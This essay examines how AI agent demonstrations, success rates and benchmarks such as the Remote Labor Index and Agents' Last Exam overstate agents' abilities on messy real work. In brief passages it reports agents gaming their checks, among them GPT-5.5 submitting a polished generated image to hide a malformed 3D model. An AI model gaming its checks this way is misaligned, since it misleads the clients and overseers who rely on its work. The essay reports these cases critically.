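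A seller may also say nothing about messy tasks because it doesn't know how its agent performs on them. No task in METR's original collection had a messiness score above 8, and few companies have measured their agents on anything messier. A buyer who can't tell whether a seller has no result or is hiding a poor one has no good reason to assume the worst, which makes it easier for a company to hide a poor result.

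Finally, unravelling depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory game, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

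Senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and receivers who got no number tended to guess too high. Senders predicted these guesses fairly accurately, so staying silent was a sensible response to trusting partners. Receivers became more sceptical when they were repeatedly told the true numbers. Buyers of AI agents get much less feedback. A company may buy one agent a year, and it may take months to discover how well it works. But a professional buyer has far more money at stake than a player in a laboratory, and more reason to ask questions.

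The film market offers some evidence, because studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before its release. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% higher box office revenue in the United States. Those films also disappointed audiences more. This is a correlation, but it suggests that many people don't treat missing reviews as a warning.

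### Two showcases, factor by factor

Two of the best-known demonstrations of 2026 are a compiler written by Anthropic's agents and a robot that sorted parts in Mercedes-Benz factories. Both were real, and the people behind them published some of the conditions they were done under.

| Factor | C compiler, February 2026 | Sorting brackets, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Exact: compile C programs, including the Linux kernel | Exact: put brackets into a container in the order the production line needs |
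| Check on the work | Existing test suites and a finished compiler to compare with | Easy: a person can see whether each bracket is in its place |
| Changes from outside | None of importance | Loose parts, in factories that were in use |
| Mistakes | Easy to undo, because the agents saved earlier versions of the code | Probably easy to correct if someone notices before assembly |
| Unwritten knowledge | Little, since C is an old and well-documented language | Unclear; the model had a few weeks of extra training |
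| Interacting requirements | Many, especially near the end | Speed and accuracy, but Google DeepMind published no times |

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, using about $20,000 of computing. The compiler can build a working Linux system for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

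Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment, and the $20,000 doesn't include his time. He collected good test suites, wrote programs to check the results, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. He writes that the check must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. The agents worked in sealed containers without internet access. Claude once accidentally shut down the loop that kept it running. This is harmless in a container but could be serious on a company's server.

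Even with these tests, the agents got stuck compiling the Linux kernel. Each agent could work on a different failure when there were hundreds of separate tests, but the kernel was one large job, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside that selection. If it failed, the harness could swap more files back to GCC to narrow down the search. This let the agents work on different bugs at the same time. The method needs a finished program to compare against, which a customer who wants a program that nobody has written before doesn't have.

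The compiler project did thoroughly test one kind of mess, the interacting requirements of a large program. Near the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before, and stricter automatic checks didn't fully solve the problem. Linux also needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on some processors. Claude's compiler could produce correct code for it, but the result was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler passes that piece to GCC. The demonstration video also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Claude's own versions still had bugs.

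Carlini discloses all this himself. He adds that the compiler's output runs more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off, and that the compiler can't yet replace a real one. Someone who saw only the video wouldn't learn about any of these limitations.

The Mercedes-Benz trial took place on real production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model that controlled the robots and presented it as more dexterous, reliable and safe in real-world environments. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the humanoid robot Apollo 2 placed loose metal brackets in designated containers at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One model tracked the work while another moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind calls the project a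 proof of concept.

Loose brackets lie at different angles and cover one another, so the robot had to handle more variety than a machine that always finds its part in the same spot. But its goal was exactly specified, the range of objects was narrow, and it didn't have to decide what the line needed.

The 96% is hard to interpret. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the company didn't disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line ran. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 trials, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The figure's meaning also depends on what counts as one success. If it is for single brackets and a container needs ten, the robot would fill about 66% of containers correctly, assuming its errors are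 independent. If it is for whole containers, the robot would place more than 99% of brackets correctly.

According to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Jeff Cardenas, who runs the robot's maker, Apptronik, said that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly on real factory lines. That is encouraging because it compares the same skill in practice and in the factory. But Cardenas sells the robots, and the report gives no figure for the drop, which would be the most useful number.

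### Filmed tasks with low success rates

In July 2026, Google DeepMind had released a video of robots running an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that the video showed robots putting a tape into a boombox, screwing in a light bulb and tying up a rubbish bag. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates the company published. A robot with five-fingered hands successfully screwed in a bulb 36% of the time, tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time and unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time.

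If the filmed robots had been as reliable as the tested ones, the chance that both the bulb and bag tasks would succeed on the first take would have been about 16%. With five takes of the bulb task, the chance of at least one success would have been 89%. Nobody outside the company knows how many takes it needed, and the filmed set-up may have been easier than the tests. But the incentive argument still needs its exception for recordings, because Google DeepMind did film tasks that its robots usually fail, and viewers could not tell that from the video.

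Journalists could check the video against the published figures. Engadget, describing the video, called the results "fairly impressive", while The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* used the company's own numbers to report that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they would give readers quite different expectations.

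Percentages can also mislead when they show only improvement. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, the company reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the type of task. A 100% rise means the rate doubled, which could be from 45% to 90% or from 10% to 20%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the actual rates. Success rose from zero to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from zero to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains in a few months, but the robot still fails at sweeping about half the time, and a person then has to finish the job.

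The dustpan results also show how much scores depend on the exact test. Google DeepMind reported 32% on a dustpan task in July, but the older model scored zero on a dustpan task in November. The robots, brushes or rules presumably differed. A buyer whose floor and dustpan differ from those in both tests can't be sure which score is closer to what they would get.

### Trials, reputation and the law

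A customer can avoid much of this selection by asking for a trial on its own work. If the agent in the invented example attempted 20 of the customer's typical jobs, it would succeed at about eight. Its chance of succeeding at 15 or more would be about three in a thousand, so even a short trial would expose a promised 90% success rate as false. A seller who expects such a trial gains little from overpromising. The trial no longer protects the customer if the seller helps to choose the jobs or tidies the files first, and a two-week trial may end before anyone notices a mistake in the quarterly accounts.

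Reputation is one reason to publish limitations, though it works more slowly. Companies that sell to the same customers every year lose by disappointing them, and researchers want their colleagues to believe their next result. Carlini published a list of limitations, but it is in a long article for engineers, and a video can reach people who will never read it. A start-up that needs money this year may also care less about what its customers will think in three years.

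False demonstrations are easier to challenge in court than selective ones. In 1965 the United States Supreme Court sided with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, against the makers of a television commercial for Colgate-Palmolive's shaving cream. In the commercial, a razor seemed to shave sandpaper clean moments after someone applied the cream. The "sandpaper" was really loose sand on a sheet of plexiglass, because real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking. The Court held that the commercial was deceptive because it presented this mock-up as a real test. If the company had used real but unusually soft sandpaper, the case would have been harder to bring.

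The FTC also applies these rules to AI products. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", partly because the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. American rules cover misleading omissions as well as false statements. But to act against an unfaked video of an easy task, the agency would have to show what a reasonable viewer would conclude about harder tasks the video doesn't mention.

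Vague claims are also difficult to challenge. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes the model as able to control "any type of robot" and complete "unexpected, changeable, and complex tasks". The Mercedes-Benz trial involved one type of robot and one task that the company had trained for, so it is consistent with the broader claim but provides little evidence for it. A regulator would struggle to prove the claim false, since the model might well handle some unexpected tasks on some other robots.

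### Showing what is possible

Companies can reply that a demonstration is only meant to show what is possible, not what happens on average. This is a good defence of many demonstrations. If somebody believes that agents cannot write a compiler capable of building Linux, one success proves them wrong, however many attempts failed and however favourable the conditions were.

Carlini calls the compiler a "capability benchmark". He wants to know what models can only just achieve now, to prepare for what they will do reliably later. He gave the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Because he reports the failures as well as the success, the results give some evidence of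 how fast models are improving, which a single polished demo video could not.

The defence that a demonstration only shows what is possible is weaker when a company uses it to sell a product. A buyer needs to know how often the agent will convert their customer records correctly and what it will do when it can't. A film that only shows the agent can convert records doesn't show either.

What agents can do also depends on the conditions. Carlini's agents wrote a compiler, but they had good existing tests, GCC to compare against, and a researcher who kept repairing the checks. Carlini warns that it is easy to see autonomous agents pass the tests and assume the job is done, and says it rarely is.

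## What success on clean tasks says about messy work

Carlini was talking about a compiler, but people often make the same inference about whole occupations. They reason that agents can already finish clean tasks that take a person about a week, and that most jobs consist of tasks no longer than that. They expect the complications missing from clean tasks to make little difference, and they expect agents to overcome any that do matter as quickly as they have been improving at clean tasks. They conclude that agents will soon be able to do most jobs.

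This argument has four premises: agents can do clean tasks of that length, jobs consist of such tasks, the complications missing from clean tasks matter little, and progress on clean tasks carries over to messy ones. The argument can still hold if the complications matter a lot, as long as progress carries over.

### How often the agent succeeds

In 2025, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails if agents could do tasks that took an hour. Part of the answer was reliability, since an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. The best models then had horizons of about an hour, but they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Extrapolating to a 99% success rate gave a task length of less than a minute.

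The same calculation works for newer agents. With the average slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives the length of task $t$ at which an agent with horizon $h$ succeeds with probability $p$:

$$t = h\cdot 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/0.6}$$

| Success rate needed | Agent with a one-hour horizon | Agent with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 8 hours |
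| 95% | 2 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 12 minutes |

In November 2026, Faisal reported a horizon of roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. By the table's estimate, an agent with that horizon would still fail one in a hundred tasks that take a person 12 minutes. That failure rate may be fine for drafting emails but not for paying suppliers. The last two rows are rough because the slope comes from older agents. Kwa and colleagues also warn that measuring success rates of 95% or more requires a very large set of tasks with almost no faulty ones.

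People aren't perfectly reliable either. Epoch AI notes that the people METR paid to attempt hour-long tasks succeeded only about half the time, though some lacked the right expertise and others gave up because their pay rewarded moving on. Models have also become more reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the length they complete 50% of the time. An employer who needs higher reliability therefore has to wait longer, but nothing in the clean-task results suggests that models won't reach it.

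Epoch AI was more concerned that a time horizon applies only to the kind of work used to measure it. METR's tasks are nearly all about software. If researchers had used chess instead, computers of the early 1990s might have had horizons of hours or days, although they could do very little else. By contrast, when Epoch AI published its argument, the best agent completed just over 40% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. People completed about 73%, typically in under two minutes each.

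### What a ten-minute task takes for granted

Even a perfectly reliable agent could do a job only if the job divided into tasks like the ones it had mastered. Epoch AI's remaining reason is that real tasks are bundled together. Replying to a job offer takes ten minutes, but the reply depends on whether the candidate wants the job and when they are free to talk. A follow-up to last week's conversation depends on what people said in it. Language models have long been able to write good emails of both kinds, but they often lack the information that determines what the email should say.

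METR starts timing when a person who knows the field reads the instructions, which contain nearly all the information needed for the task. But an email that takes ten minutes to write can draw on years of working at a company, so counting it as a ten-minute task leaves out most of what the writer needed to learn.

Being able to do each small piece of a job doesn't mean an agent can do the whole job. Almost any job is a long series of one-second actions, but Epoch AI calls it absurd to conclude that an agent that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. It argues that somebody still has to know which action comes next and, when the result is bad, which of thousands of actions caused it.

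The best reply is that an agent capable of long tasks could learn the background as part of the work. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees take about that long to settle in and start being useful, so an agent with a one-month horizon might pick up what it needs in the same way. This seems plausible when the information is in files or colleagues can answer questions, but less so when it came up in a conversation that nobody recorded. A horizon measured on self-contained tasks also doesn't test this kind of learning.

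### Work that clients paid for

If the missing complications mattered little, agents that do well on clean tasks should also do well on realistic ones. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, videos and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the input files. Three people then compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

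Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, built a larger test at the University of California, Berkeley, from projects that more than 250 professionals had already completed. They did so to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). The scores on both tests have risen quickly:

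| Test | Date | Best agent | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% |

The June figure comes from Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026). The article calls the index a new benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, but Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had launched it the previous autumn. After half a year of little progress, a Scale AI researcher who had worked on the index said in the article that she did not expect a rapid jump. Within weeks, the best score had nearly quadrupled, from 10 projects to 38.

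The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the new score. Some of the rise came from a better setup. Each agent could use more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its work before it was submitted. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar setups and reached only 8.3% and 6.3%, so the model probably accounts for much of the difference.

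The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an agent. Researchers adjusted it until it passed about 3% of older models' projects, as people had. On newer models, it passed far more projects than people did, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress, but its pass rates for the newest models were two to three times too high.

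These results also cast doubt on using a time horizon to predict how much of a varied job an agent can do. On the Remote Labor Index, agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. Current models can finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled musician. With only 15 to 38 successes per model, a modest drop in the success rate on longer projects could go undetected, but not one as steep as in METR's software tasks.

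In the same harness, GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench and 24% on Berkeley's more realistic *Agents' Last Exam*, where it completed none of the 38 hardest tasks. Messiness probably isn't the main reason for the gap. Sun and colleagues accept a task only if its result can be checked. They would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept a request to recreate a particular game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. They found that about three quarters of the failures of an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach, which they attribute mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Many tasks also call for graphical design software, which agents tended to avoid by writing scripts.

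The drop from 82% to 24% is therefore better evidence that skill at command-line work doesn't fully transfer to other professions. The rise to 38.2% is also an imperfect comparison. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports that score for 147 public tasks, while the paper used 152, and the scores changed between versions of the paper. In July, PYMNTS reported 26.2% for the GPT-5.5 agent that now has 24.0%. Still, such changes can't easily explain a gain of 14 points.

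Freelance projects are messier than coding exercises in one important way, because no program decides whether a client would be happy. But Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. They also asked freelancers for missing materials until each project was self-contained. They acknowledge that an AI system could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work excluded. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reached a similar conclusion about the index and two other tests of realistic work. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but don't think high scores would mean that agents could do whole digital professions.

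### A fixed handicap or slower growth

Low scores on messy work don't refute the argument if agents are improving at it just as fast. An agent with horizon $h$ that doubles every $D$ years will reach a horizon of $H$ after

$$T = D\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

years. Halving $h$ therefore adds one doubling, while doubling $D$ doubles the whole wait. In Kwa and colleagues' example, that was the difference between a delay of 0.6 years and one of 4.8.

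The timeline in that example is out of date, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. About 14 months after o1, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which means the horizon doubled every three to four months.

Even if agents improve at the same rate on clean and messy tasks, a large gap between the two can mean a long delay. Greenblatt's estimates imply that agents' horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily verified software work as on work picked at random inside AI companies. The horizon on the random work would have to double between five and six times to reach the current horizon on the software work. That would take more than three years at the 218 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues assumed, or about a year and a half at the recent pace. A forecast that agents will take over a job as soon as they can do its clean version could be too early by that much.

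In METR's 2025 comparison, agents improved about equally on cleaner and messier tasks, which suggests a fixed handicap. The trend in maintainers' acceptance of agents' code is weak evidence of slower growth. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a much wider range of jobs. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on over 6,000 tasks based on a US government list of what people do at work. The researchers found that AI was improving continuously and broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow areas. This supports the view that progress carries over from one field to another. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, which probably excludes many of the complications that depend on colleagues, live systems or missing knowledge.

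The question became more pressing in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

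Some of that uncertainty comes from the choice of data. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Different analyses of the index gave estimates of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

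The words "well-specified" leave open whether progress on other work has sped up too. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. If progress on messy work has not sped up, agents' performance on it is falling further behind their performance on clean work. Suppose agents' horizons on both kinds of work used to double every seven months, and the clean horizon now doubles every three and a half while the messy one still takes seven. In a year, the clean horizon would grow almost elevenfold and the messy one just over threefold. A messy horizon that started the year at half the length of the clean one would end it at about 15%. The agent would be much better at messy work than before, but its benchmark scores would be a much worse guide to how well it did there.

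METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but this doesn't settle whether the progress will carry over to messy work. Agents may help most with research where an experiment gives a quick, clear score, which would favour further progress on clean tasks. But if they save researchers time on routine engineering, the researchers could use that time to work on the problems that agents still handle badly. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year. Measuring progress on messy work separately will therefore matter more.

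### Cleaning up the work

Companies can use agents that haven't mastered messy work if they can make the work cleaner. Supermarkets did something similar in the 1970s, when manufacturers began printing barcodes on packaging, so checkout scanners could identify a tin of soup without having to recognize what it looked like.

Mistral did the same for its agents before they converted the energy operator's Fortran simulator. Its comparison system let the agents check their work, and the new documentation gave them much of the knowledge they lacked.

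Whether such preparation saves time depends largely on how often the work comes up. Suppose a clerk spends three hours a month converting customer records. Preparing the job for an agent takes 20 hours, because somebody has to record which export to use, write a test and find out which programs read the file. If checking the result then takes half an hour a month, the company saves two and a half hours a month and makes up the preparation time after eight months. If the company converts its records only once, the preparation takes nearly seven times as long as the clerk would have taken to do the job. If the billing system changes every six months and somebody has to redo the preparation, the company never makes up the time. Agents can do some of the preparation themselves, which would make it worthwhile for rarer jobs.

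Other obstacles are harder to measure in hours. Epoch AI argues that to automate email fully, a company could easily give an agent access to people's calendars, but might also have to record their in-person conversations. That would create security and privacy problems, and many people would have to get used to having much of their day recorded. The agent would also need information about each person's preferences, including which opportunities interest them and how they like to write.

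Some mess also exists because nobody has made a decision. If billing and marketing need different versions of the same customer file, better documentation won't resolve the conflict. Someone with authority has to decide which department takes priority, and may put that off until one of them complains.

A company also can't clean up complications it doesn't know about. The invoices would still fail if nobody had remembered the nightly job, however tidy the customer-records task looked.
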